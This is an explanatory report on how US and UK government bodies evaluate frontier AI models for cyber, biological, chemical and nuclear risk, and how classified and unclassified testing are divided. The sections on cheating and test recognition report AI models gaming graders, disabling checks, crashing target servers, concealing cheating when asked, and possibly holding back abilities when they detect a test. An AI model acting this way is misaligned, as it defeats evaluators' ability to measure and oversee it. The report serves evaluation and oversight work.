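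In the British tests, by contrast, o1 scored lower than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on challenges at the level of a technical non-expert, with a Pass@10 of 79% against 90%. For the 13 apprentice-level challenges, the joint report gives o1 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results, against 46% for Claude. Six solved challenges out of 13 would make 46%, but no whole number of them makes 36%. The differences were mostly within the margin of error, so the two institutes' results don't contradict each other, but a government that had seen only one set could have ranked the models differently from one that had seen only the other.

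NIST has since published guidance on this kind of statistics, NIST AI 800-3, which distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. On Cybench, benchmark accuracy would be o1's success rate on those 40 challenges, and the only uncertainty would come from randomness between attempts. The standard errors above refer to generalized accuracy, which is the one that matters for security because no attacker will face those particular 40 challenges.

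NIST also recommends a family of methods called generalized linear mixed models. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that the chance *p* of success depends on the ability θ of the AI model *m* and the difficulty *b* of the task *t*:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = θₘ − bₜ

The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full table of successes and failures. This uses the pairing automatically and can estimate uncertainty more precisely if the assumptions about how difficulty varies are right. No statistical method can correct for tasks that don't resemble real attacks closely enough. The institutes also note that their error bars do not cover the effect of building the test software differently.

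### The same steps in biology

For biology, the threat is a person who wants to grow or alter a dangerous organism and needs help with the laboratory work. The American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. It chose these over textbook questions because models already did about as well as experts on many tests of textbook knowledge. PhD-level biologists had also answered the LAB-Bench questions, so the institute had a human baseline.

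| Question set | Number of questions | What it covers | o1 compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | Below, but close when o1 had software tools |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Multi-step procedures for assembling DNA | Below on single answers; about equal on the most frequent of 20 answers |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Understanding and correcting laboratory procedures | Below |
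| FigQA | 181 | Interpreting figures in research papers | Below |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpreting tables in research papers | About equal |

Elicitation also affected these results. According to US AISI and UK AISI, the biologists had been free to use outside tools on the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI gave o1 a Python interpreter with packages for sequence analysis. This raised its score on the sequence questions considerably.

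The biologists could choose "insufficient information", but the testers required the models to pick an answer every time. To make the scores comparable, the testers gave the biologists the score of a random guess on each question they had skipped. A different rule would have changed the human baseline and therefore the gap between o1 and the biologists.

Multiple-choice questions let a model succeed by ruling out the wrong answers. The US evaluators checked for this by rewriting 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce the answer itself, and its score generally fell. Many of its wrong answers were off by one, such as giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 instead of 379. Strict marking counts such an answer as wrong, although the error might make little difference in a laboratory.

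The questions also don't test practical work. Someone who can correct a written procedure may still contaminate the cells, misjudge when a culture is ready, or be unable to buy the materials. The American institute said it was uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk, and suggested that studies of people doing laboratory tasks would be better evidence. A low score on a test like this is somewhat reassuring, because a model that doesn't understand a procedure is unlikely to teach it well, but a high score mainly shows that the evaluator needs a more demanding test.

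### DualChem

The NIST center's work on chemistry has led to DualChem, a 600-question benchmark that tests both what a model knows and whether it recognizes danger. Scale AI published it in October 2026, and the best of roughly 30 models scored about 67%. The center and Scale began collaborating in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) says that government specialists advised on the benchmark's scope and on how to sort the questions into types, while Scale contributed its experience in building tests.

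DualChem's questions cover molecular design, synthesis and the handling of chemical information. Most earlier tests in this field used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse from a few keywords. According to FedScoop, DualChem instead uses realistic questions that a legitimate chemist or an attacker might ask, so a model has to weigh the likely benefit against the risk.

Scale found that the models did this badly. Their ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts' ratings. The researchers had also expected the models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such relationship. The models mostly answered even the questions they had recognized as dangerous, so a developer that had trained its model to flag dangerous questions could not assume that it would also refuse them.

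With 600 questions, the score depends much less on which questions happened to be chosen than it does on Cybench. If the questions are treated as a simple random sample, a score of 67% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, compared with about 16 points for o1's 45%. The 67% is still hard to interpret because the results Scale gave FedScoop don't include a score for human chemists, so they don't show whether the best models are at the level of a student or a specialist. The models were also tested alone. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model, and measuring that requires testing novices who are using one.

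### Measuring uplift

To measure uplift, researchers assign people at random to two groups and give both the same task. One group may use the model and the other may not. If *Y* is the result, such as the share of people who complete the task, then:

Uplift = average *Y* with the model − average *Y* without it

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the group with the model contains more capable people. The group without the model needs realistic alternatives. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, defines uplift against a "status quo" such as access to the internet.

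Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with the model and 100 attempt it with only the internet, and 25 of the first group and 10 of the second complete it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. That is a fairly rough estimate for a trial of 200 people, each of whom might need days in a supervised laboratory. The number of people and the time required are a large part of why evaluators rely so heavily on automated tests.

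Studies on computers are cheaper than laboratory studies. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems that needed no laboratory and had up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also did better than experts who had only the internet. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

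A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. A fourfold gain would bring the novices to about 20% correct if the control group had answered 5% of the questions correctly, but to about 80% if it had answered 20% correctly.

The study also found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A model's own score can therefore overstate what a novice achieves with it today. The gap could narrow as people become better at using models, so a single measurement of uplift could understate the risk a year later, even if the model hadn't changed.

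Running the experiment creates other difficulties. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who conduct such trials and found methodological problems at every stage. The solutions they document include shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation systems that track versions. Tracking matters because a developer may update a model during a trial, leaving participants in the same group using different versions.

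NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on Special Publication 2400-801, its November 2026 draft on measuring uplift. Without a final version, two agencies could both report "uplift" while differing on who counts as a novice, what the control group may use, and what counts as success.

### From a score to a judgment of risk

A test score is not enough to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Someone also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, what else they would need, how much damage they could do, and how much the model would help defenders. US AISI and UK AISI stated that readers should not take their results as an indication that o1 was safe or appropriate for release.

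Specialists with experience of real attacks can judge some things that a score doesn't measure. They can often tell from the record of a model's attempts whether it found a flaw by sound reasoning or by trying a long list of standard tricks. For the o1 test, specialists from the American institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read these records and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models' strengths and weaknesses would mean for real operations.

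Judging by the published results, o1 would have helped an attacker little more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet already could, apart from some skill in breaking weak cryptography. It also did no better in software and AI development, scoring 48% on the American institute's tasks, compared with 49% for the best earlier model. These conclusions apply only to the tasks tested and the effort the testers could put in.

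NIST discusses the wider problem as construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In one of its examples, developers claim that a model is good at "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark has only measured how accurately the model answers math problems. Claiming that a model "can hack" because it has solved capture-the-flag challenges has the same weakness.

The center addresses the planning and reporting of such tests in a draft called NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks and draws on its own evaluations of frontier models. As NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it, the draft has three parts:

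- defining what the evaluation is for and selecting benchmarks;
- setting up and running the tests;
- analyzing and reporting the results.

An evaluator who picks a convenient benchmark before deciding what to measure may end up measuring the wrong thing. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation, and says they are particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short. It calls its benchmarking practices preliminary.

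Other governments are working on the same problems. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists practices and unresolved questions from the network, whose members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

### Models that cheat

A model can get the right answer without having the ability being tested. In November 2025 the NIST center published the results of searching the records of its past evaluations with an AI tool for reading transcripts. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which the model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the automatic marking without doing the intended task.

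The center found both kinds. On Cybench, models searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs of the challenges. On a coding benchmark, some looked up later versions of the software that already contained the fix, and others disabled the checks meant to test their work. On the center's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of known software vulnerabilities, models crashed the target server by overloading it instead of exploiting the vulnerability.

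Models solved tasks by cheating in at least 4.8% of the records for the vulnerability test, 0.3% for Cybench, and 0.1% to 0.2% for each kind of cheating on the coding benchmark. The true rates may be higher because the search may have missed cases. Even a small rate can matter under Pass@10, because one stolen flag is enough to count a challenge as solved. In a Cybench test with 400 attempts, 0.3% is about one attempt, which can add 2.5 points to the score.

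The center recommends closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt, and reading transcripts for signs of cheating. It also wants evaluators to agree on what a model may use in each benchmark. Cutting off the internet would stop models from looking up flags, but it would also remove a resource that any real attacker has, so the best rule depends on what the test is for.

Later work suggests that stating the rules will not be enough to prevent cheating. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models all attempted to cheat in British tests using capture-the-flag challenges. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning text. Evaluators therefore have to check records of a model's commands and network traffic as well as what it wrote.

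### Models that recognize a test

A model that detects that it is being tested might behave differently than it would in real use. It could refuse more often, which would make its safeguards look better than they are, or hold back its abilities, which would make it look less dangerous. NIST's two categories of cheating do not cover the second case, because they concern models that score too high.

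Any model trained on text about hacking competitions could easily recognize a capture-the-flag challenge as an exercise. In a typical prompt from the British part of the o1 test, the testers told the model that a flag was hidden at a certain address and asked whether it could find it. Recognizing the exercise isn't a problem in itself, since human competitors also know they are competing. It makes the score misleading only if it changes how hard the model tries.

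Evaluators can make the tasks look more like ordinary work, for example by replacing the flag with a realistic file and adding other users and irrelevant data to the network. They can run the same task with and without obvious clues that it is a test and compare the results. If they have the model's weights, they can train it briefly on similar tasks. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability but had not been using it.

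Reading a model's reasoning text can show that it thinks it is in a test, but only if the model writes this down. The British finding on cheating is a reason not to rely on this method. If models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, they may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no sign of suspicion is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

### Tests that have become too easy

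Once every model can solve a task, the task no longer helps to tell them apart, and this can happen quickly. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to an average of 50% by the time of the report.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to examine which biology test questions still provide information. Like the equation above, the method estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. They found that many of the tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a harder group still does. Recent models have made most of their gains on these harder tasks, which are also the ones researchers consider most relevant to real risks.

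An average score can hide such gains. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and every recent model answers the same 80 correctly. If a new model answers 10 of the remaining 20 where its predecessor answered 5, the score rises only from 85% to 90%, although the number of difficult questions answered correctly has doubled. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting results on the difficult questions separately and retiring the ones that every model can answer.

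They also need new, harder tasks, which take longer to write and require better experts to check. The human baseline also becomes more expensive, because few people can do the tasks and each attempt may take days. US AISI and UK AISI considered it inherently difficult to write automated tests at the level of a state's hackers, who have large resources and use sophisticated methods. Some of those methods are classified, which limits how closely an unclassified test can reproduce them.

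## How the work is divided between unclassified and classified testing

An unclassified test can imitate a real attack only as far as is possible without classified information. President Biden first divided the work between unclassified and classified testers in October 2024, in National Security Memorandum 25. President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for cyber capabilities only.

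### Why some tests have to be secret

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because information about their design is Restricted Data from the moment it exists. The Atomic Energy Act also applies that label to information about their manufacture and use, and about producing the nuclear material in them, unless the government has declassified it. If an evaluator asks a model for the size of a part inside a warhead, the evaluator needs the true figure to mark the answer, and a score sheet that marks the model's figure correct would confirm it to every reader. The answer key and the marked results therefore have to stay in an approved facility, even if the question is harmless.

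The government reads the act as also covering facts that someone works out from public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author said he had used only unclassified material. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether such a ban is constitutional. A model trained on public text could in principle work out the same facts as that author, and a tester could then end up with Restricted Data without having put any into the test.

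A biology test might expose an intelligence source. Suppose an agency learns from an informant that a foreign laboratory keeps failing at one step in growing a pathogen. A question about that step would be among the most useful in the test, because it would show whether a model could solve the problem. But the question would also reveal that the United States knew about the failures, and the foreign government could start looking for the informant.

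In cyber testing, the most realistic target is a copy of a real network, such as one used by a foreign air-defense system or the control room of an American power company. To build the copy, testers must record the network's machines and their weaknesses. An attacker who stole that record would have much of what they needed to attack the real network.

Undisclosed software flaws are sensitive for a similar reason, because anyone who learns of one can use it until the program's maker fixes it. An intelligence agency may know of a flaw because its own hackers use it. Such a flaw makes a very good test question, since no solution to it can be in a model's training data. If the question leaked, the agency would lose a tool and the program's users would be exposed to attack.

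Flaws that developers themselves find can need the same care. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, announced that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies and the companies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies still did not name the affected systems, since naming them would have told attackers where to look.

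Harmless items can also become sensitive when combined. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and if disclosing that connection would damage national security. For example, an evaluator might arrange 30 laboratory procedures from published papers into a test of every stage in making a nerve agent. A reader could learn from the test which procedures to use and in what order, which the separate papers do not show. If the evaluator added the stages at which models give reliable help, the reader could also learn when to ask a model.

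A complete benchmark could also let an adversary work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the secrecy of the new cyber process but acknowledges this reason for it.

Executive Order 13526 also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to spare an agency embarrassment. An agency could not properly classify a test just because it had gone badly, though few outsiders would be able to tell if it did.

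### What classified testing adds and what it costs

Classified testing is most useful for judging how much a model could help the most capable attackers. The hardest British challenges for o1 were at the level of an individual expert, and none tested the skills of a well-resourced state. The NSA, which employs people with those skills, could give a model a job that its own staff have done, on a copy of the same network, and compare the times. If the staff took three weeks and the model took a day, that would be direct evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could gain from the model.

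Classified information about threats also helps testers choose which tasks to test. If intelligence reports show that groups trying to make a chemical weapon usually fail at purifying it, testers can concentrate on purification. Without those reports, they would have to spread their effort over every stage or guess which ones matter most.

These benefits come with delays, because the model has to be moved onto a computer system approved for secret material. By May 2026 the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had set up a joint task force to assess how commercial models could safely run on their most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The task force focused mainly on using the models, but classified tests face the same obstacle. Frontier models also need large amounts of specialized hardware.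 In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Memorandum 25, Trump ordered a plan for secure computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national-security uses, both of which depend on funding from Congress.

Cleared staff are scarce too, because a background investigation can take months and the government ordinarily gives clearances only to American citizens. Many of the people who know most about frontier models are not citizens. Memorandum 25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), attributes much of the American AI industry's strength to immigrant scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. It also describes a shortage of AI talent in government and suggests faster clearances as one remedy.

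The shortage can affect the results. In an unclassified test, the developer's engineers can help the testers get good work out of the model, and the model can search the internet. In a classified test, only engineers with clearances can see the tasks, and the network is cut off from the internet. Classified tasks may be more realistic, but the elicitation may be worse, so a low score on a classified test is not necessarily more reassuring than one on an unclassified test.

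Mistakes are also harder to find in a classified report, because only cleared people with a need to know can read it. They would be relatively few, and many of them would work for the agency that wrote it. By contrast, any reader of the published report on o1 can see that its two figures for one British result disagree.

### The division in Memorandum 25

Biden signed Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024. It divided the testing by subject and classification level, and set deadlines counted in days from the signing.

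| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Department of Energy | Seek to develop the ability to test for nuclear and radiological risks, with classified and unclassified tests | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| AI Safety Institute (now the NIST center) | Pursue unclassified tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
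| Department of Energy | Complete first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it at the right classification level | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Department of Energy, Department of Homeland Security and AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
| Department of Energy | Set up a pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests | 270 days (21 July 2025) |
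| AI Safety Institute and Department of Energy | Each send the President a first yearly report on its findings | 270 days (21 July 2025) |

The institute was to lead unclassified testing of models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy", a model's ability to act without supervision. It was also to consider risks to privacy and civil rights where appropriate. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy instead, even for unclassified testing. This avoided a practical problem, because a NIST scientist without access to Restricted Data would have no safe way of knowing whether a set of public nuclear questions contained any.

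The Department of Energy was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Under the White House text, the NNSA was to have regularly updated automated tests and an interface through which specialists could question a model themselves. It was also to develop the technical and legal means to move models, including developers' proprietary ones, into its facilities quickly. It was to test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might improve its performance, since a foreign weapons program that obtained the weights could also train the model further.

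The 30-day limit for the first nuclear evaluations began only when the NNSA had the model at the right classification level. If a developer's lawyers and the department spent three months agreeing on how to transfer the model, those months did not count. The limit therefore covered only the NNSA's testing, and the government could learn the result months after a model was completed.

The NSA was to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute and work through its own AI Security Center, which the government has since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. CISA, which had no classified tests of its own to run, was to help apply the institute's guidance, while its parent department provided threat information and helped interpret the chemical and biological results.

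The division of work was least developed for chemical and biological testing. The memorandum set up unclassified tests at once, but for classified tests it ordered only a roadmap and a pilot project. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons, and a secret American laboratory that measured how well an AI system could help make such weapons might look like a violation to other governments. The Convention has no inspectors who could visit the laboratory and check.

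Any agency that tested a model for safety had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute was also to be the government's main contact with developers when a test found a serious danger. It would have had an overview of all the testing, if it had enough staff cleared to read the classified results.

Memorandum 25 kept this work separate from the government's decisions about which models to use for its own national-security purposes. An agency that wanted a model for intelligence analysis had to evaluate it for that purpose itself. The separation matters because the same result can count as a risk in one kind of test and a benefit in the other. For example, a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws would worry a tester concerned about attackers but appeal to an agency that wants a better hacking tool.

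### What the agencies carried out, and what replaced the memorandum

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, before any of the testing deadlines had passed. On his first day in office, Trump revoked the executive order on which the memorandum was based, but he left the memorandum formally in force for more than 16 months. It was therefore up to his administration whether the agencies carried it out.

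The unclassified part went ahead. The institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce within a month of the memorandum's signing, and its test of o1 in December 2024 was the kind of pre-release test the memorandum called for. Under Trump, the center continued to test unreleased models.

There is much less evidence for the classified part. Anthropic has said that the NNSA began assessing its models for nuclear risk in April 2024, before the memorandum, so the Department of Energy already had some experience with this work. By April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to two sources cited in The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. This shows that the NSA could get a frontier model, even from a company the Pentagon was trying to exclude as a supplier, but not that it had built the rapid testing system the memorandum required. The Department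 of Energy's roadmap and pilot project may also exist, but the reports on this work were to go to the President and other officials, not to the public.

The new memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. It mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* describes it the same way. The White House text requires new testing methods from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence within 120 days, but places them among measures to ensure that the government's own AI systems are reliable and secure. An agency could follow those methods and still not learn whether a commercial model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computer systems.

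NSPM-11 does not mention NIST and is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. It assigns no agency to test commercial models for biological, chemical or nuclear dangers, though a classified annex, due within 90 days, may do so. The Department of Energy keeps its responsibility for Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, and the NIST center keeps its mandate from the Commerce Department. But the presidential instruction that had connected their work, with its deadlines and its requirement to share results, is gone.

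### The classified cyber process in Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA Director (acting for the Pentagon) and the CISA Director (acting for the Department of Homeland Security) 60 days to set up a new process for frontier models. According to the Federal Register, the process has two parts. The first is a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second is a voluntary framework through which developers bring their models to the government.

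The Director of the NSA decides whether a model has passed the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials. When the three officials design the benchmarking process, they must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, among others. The order does not require the NSA Director to consult Commerce on whether a particular model counts as covered, even if NIST's own center has tested it.

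The framework allows a developer to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners;
- help choose those partners, which are outside organizations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still be within the order's terms. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that gave its partners a model for a month could therefore let the government see it up to two months before public release.

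The Federal Register text is less clear about what comes before the designation. The access period applies to covered models, but the NSA cannot tell whether a model is covered until it has tested the model. A developer must therefore provide some access earlier, on terms that the order does not specify. The threshold is also classified, so an uncleared developer cannot compare its own test results with it to see whether it should ask.

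The process covers only cyber ability. A model that writes mediocre software but can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would score poorly on the benchmark. The NSA's director would then have no reason to designate it, and the developer could release it without using the framework. The government could still learn of the danger through the NIST center's unclassified tests if the developer had signed an agreement with the center.

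The order's cyber focus reflects the circumstances in which Trump signed it. In April 2026, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws so well that only selected organizations would get it. Hospitals and banks needed help finding flaws in their own software before attackers did, and most of the order's other provisions are about defending networks. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, describes the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Both had wanted security to count for more in model evaluations.

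Other officials were unhappy with the arrangement, some because they thought the order gave a new group work that the NIST center was already doing, according to people who spoke to the newspaper. That objection is reasonable for unclassified cyber testing, which the center had done since 2024. But the center's published methods could not reproduce a state's secret techniques, so a classified benchmark need not duplicate those methods. Outsiders cannot tell how much the two overlap because they cannot check what is in the benchmark.

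### What is known of the framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August 2026 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials planned to meet companies that week to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still confidential in September.

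One rule did become public. In August the White House told leading developers that the program would exclude models released with publicly available weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The government can still test these models after release, but testing before release would be most valuable for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone can train the safeguards away. Under this rule, a company could release the weights of a model as skilled at hacking as Mythos without the NSA first testing it through the program.

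The same article reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an event in Maryland on 27 August that the agency was talking to developers to gain "access to all the models". He did not name the companies, confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model, or say whether the arrangement was fully running. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency as taking a key role in the testing program.

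Access to "all the models" goes far beyond the order, which provides early access only to models above the cyber threshold. This is partly because the NSA also wants to use the models. ExecutiveGov reports that the talks serve both the testing program and the agency's efforts to acquire the best technology quickly. Access could mean using a service on a company's computers, running a model in a government-controlled environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks.

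A developer might be glad to sell to the NSA and still worry about the agency both testing its models and using them. If NSA staff find during a test that a model is exceptionally good at breaking into a certain kind of system, the agency has a reason to warn the public and a reason to keep the method for itself. Memorandum 25 separated these purposes by leaving each agency to evaluate models for its own use. The order instead requires protections governing how the government may use the models it receives, which are presumably in the confidential framework.

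At least one developer, OpenAI, has taken part in a government review since August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He mentioned working with "the safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, which suggests that the review included the NIST center. It is unclear from his remarks whether the NSA ran its classified benchmark on Astra or designated it as a covered frontier model.

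### How the TRAINS Taskforce connects the two sides

The TRAINS Taskforce gives the NIST center a regular way to work with the agencies that do classified testing. It covers far more than the cyber process does, including nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. According to NIST, each member contributes expertise, equipment and resources, and the shared work includes red-teaming exercises, in which specialists try to make a model do harm. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was among the first members.

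The taskforce is useful because information moves much more easily from unclassified settings to classified ones than back. An NSA analyst can read the center's unclassified test records in a secure room and compare them with what the agency knows, but cannot send the comparison to an uncleared scientist at NIST. The analyst could still recommend, for example, that the center add more tasks involving industrial equipment, if the recommendation could be worded to reveal nothing classified. Over time, the center's tests could become more realistic without its staff learning the secret reasons for each change.

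This arrangement can also cause misunderstandings. A scientist who receives an unexplained recommendation cannot tell whether it is sound or the analyst misread the test. Staff with clearances at the NIST center could tell, so even an organization that runs only unclassified tests benefits from having some cleared people.

NIST presented the taskforce in 2024 as a way to carry out Memorandum 25, and last updated its announcement a month before Trump rescinded the memorandum. The rescission did not necessarily end the taskforce, because agencies can cooperate without a presidential instruction. In October 2026, the NIST center, the NSA and CISA jointly published their ten practices for SI control incidents. The document invites companies to report such incidents to both the NIST center and the NSA's center, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.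 The agencies were therefore still working together on the safety of testing, but this does not show how much they shared about test results.

### One model's path through both kinds of test

A hypothetical model called Larch shows how the parts could fit together under the 2026 arrangements. Its developer has an agreement with the NIST center and gives the center a version with reduced safeguards two months before trusted partners are due to get the model. The center spends two weeks on unclassified tests. In biology and chemistry, Larch does no better than models already on the market. In cybersecurity, it solves 9 of 12 expert-level held-out challenges, while the best earlier model solved 4.

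The center shares the records of these attempts with NSA and CISA specialists through the taskforce. The specialists notice that Larch often combined two minor flaws into a serious one, as experienced attackers do, and that it was still making progress when it reached its step limit. They conclude that the unclassified tests have not found the upper limit of its ability. The developer then asks the government whether Larch is a covered frontier model.

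The NSA needs a copy of Larch on an approved system, where the developer cannot see the tasks. Moving Larch there and checking that it works takes ten days. The NSA then spends a week running its benchmark, which includes a copy of a foreign government's network and several undisclosed flaws. Larch gets into the copy in 11 hours, while NSA staff needed 15 working days to get into the original network. Larch fails another task because it sets off an alarm that the staff would have known to avoid.

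The NSA's director compares the results with the threshold, consults the other officials and designates Larch as a covered frontier model. The government now has up to 30 days to examine the model further and to help choose the trusted partners, which might include a power company and a maker of hospital software. The government cannot use the order to forbid the release.

The process takes 14 + 10 + 7 + 30 = 61 days from the first unclassified test until the model reaches the trusted partners, even if the officials decide immediately. That is a long time for a developer whose competitors release new models every few months. The developer could save time by starting the transfer to the NSA during the unclassified tests, but the NSA would then spend effort installing some models that turned out not to need a classified test.

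Larch also has to pass any nuclear tests separately. The Department of Energy could run them at the same time in its own facilities, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't give the developer a framework for arranging this or make the NSA responsible for the outcome.

In this example, the unclassified tests work as a screen that directs the classified testers to the right model. The order does not require this sequence, and a developer could go straight to the NSA. Screening saves scarce staff, but a model that passes the screen by mistake never gets the more realistic test. Suppose each kind of test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated:

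| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A model counts as dangerous only if both tests flag it | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| A model counts as dangerous if either test flags it | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |

Screening follows the first rule, because a model must fail the unclassified test before it takes the classified one. The second rule catches more dangerous models, but every model that passed the unclassified test would still need a classified one. The real difference between the rules would be smaller, because the two tests' errors would be related. For instance, a model that held back its abilities could deceive both sets of testers.

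### How the two designs compare

| | Memorandum 25 (2024) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological, and autonomy | Cyber |
| Unclassified testing | Led by NIST, except nuclear | Not assigned |
| Classified testing | NSA for cyber, Department of Energy for nuclear, plans for chemical and biological | Benchmark designed by Treasury, NSA and CISA; threshold applied by the NSA's director |
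| NIST's role | Main contact for developers; received other agencies' results | Consulted on the design |
| Time with a model | No period set for developers | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What a worrying result leads to | Advice to the developer and reports to the President | Designation as a covered frontier model, which opens the way to early access and a choice of partners |
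| Status | Rescinded 5 June 2026 | In force |

Memorandum 25 covered many more dangers than the order, but it did not define how capable a model had to be before the government treated it differently, so two agencies could have disagreed about whether the same scores mattered. The order sets a threshold and names the person who applies it, so every cyber evaluation can end in a yes or a no. Participation is voluntary under both, and neither lets testers stop a release.

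The order also concentrates more authority in one agency. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the process because nobody outside the agency has the expertise and standing to catch errors. The order partly addresses this problem by listing officials to consult, but they may not have technical staff who can rerun a test.

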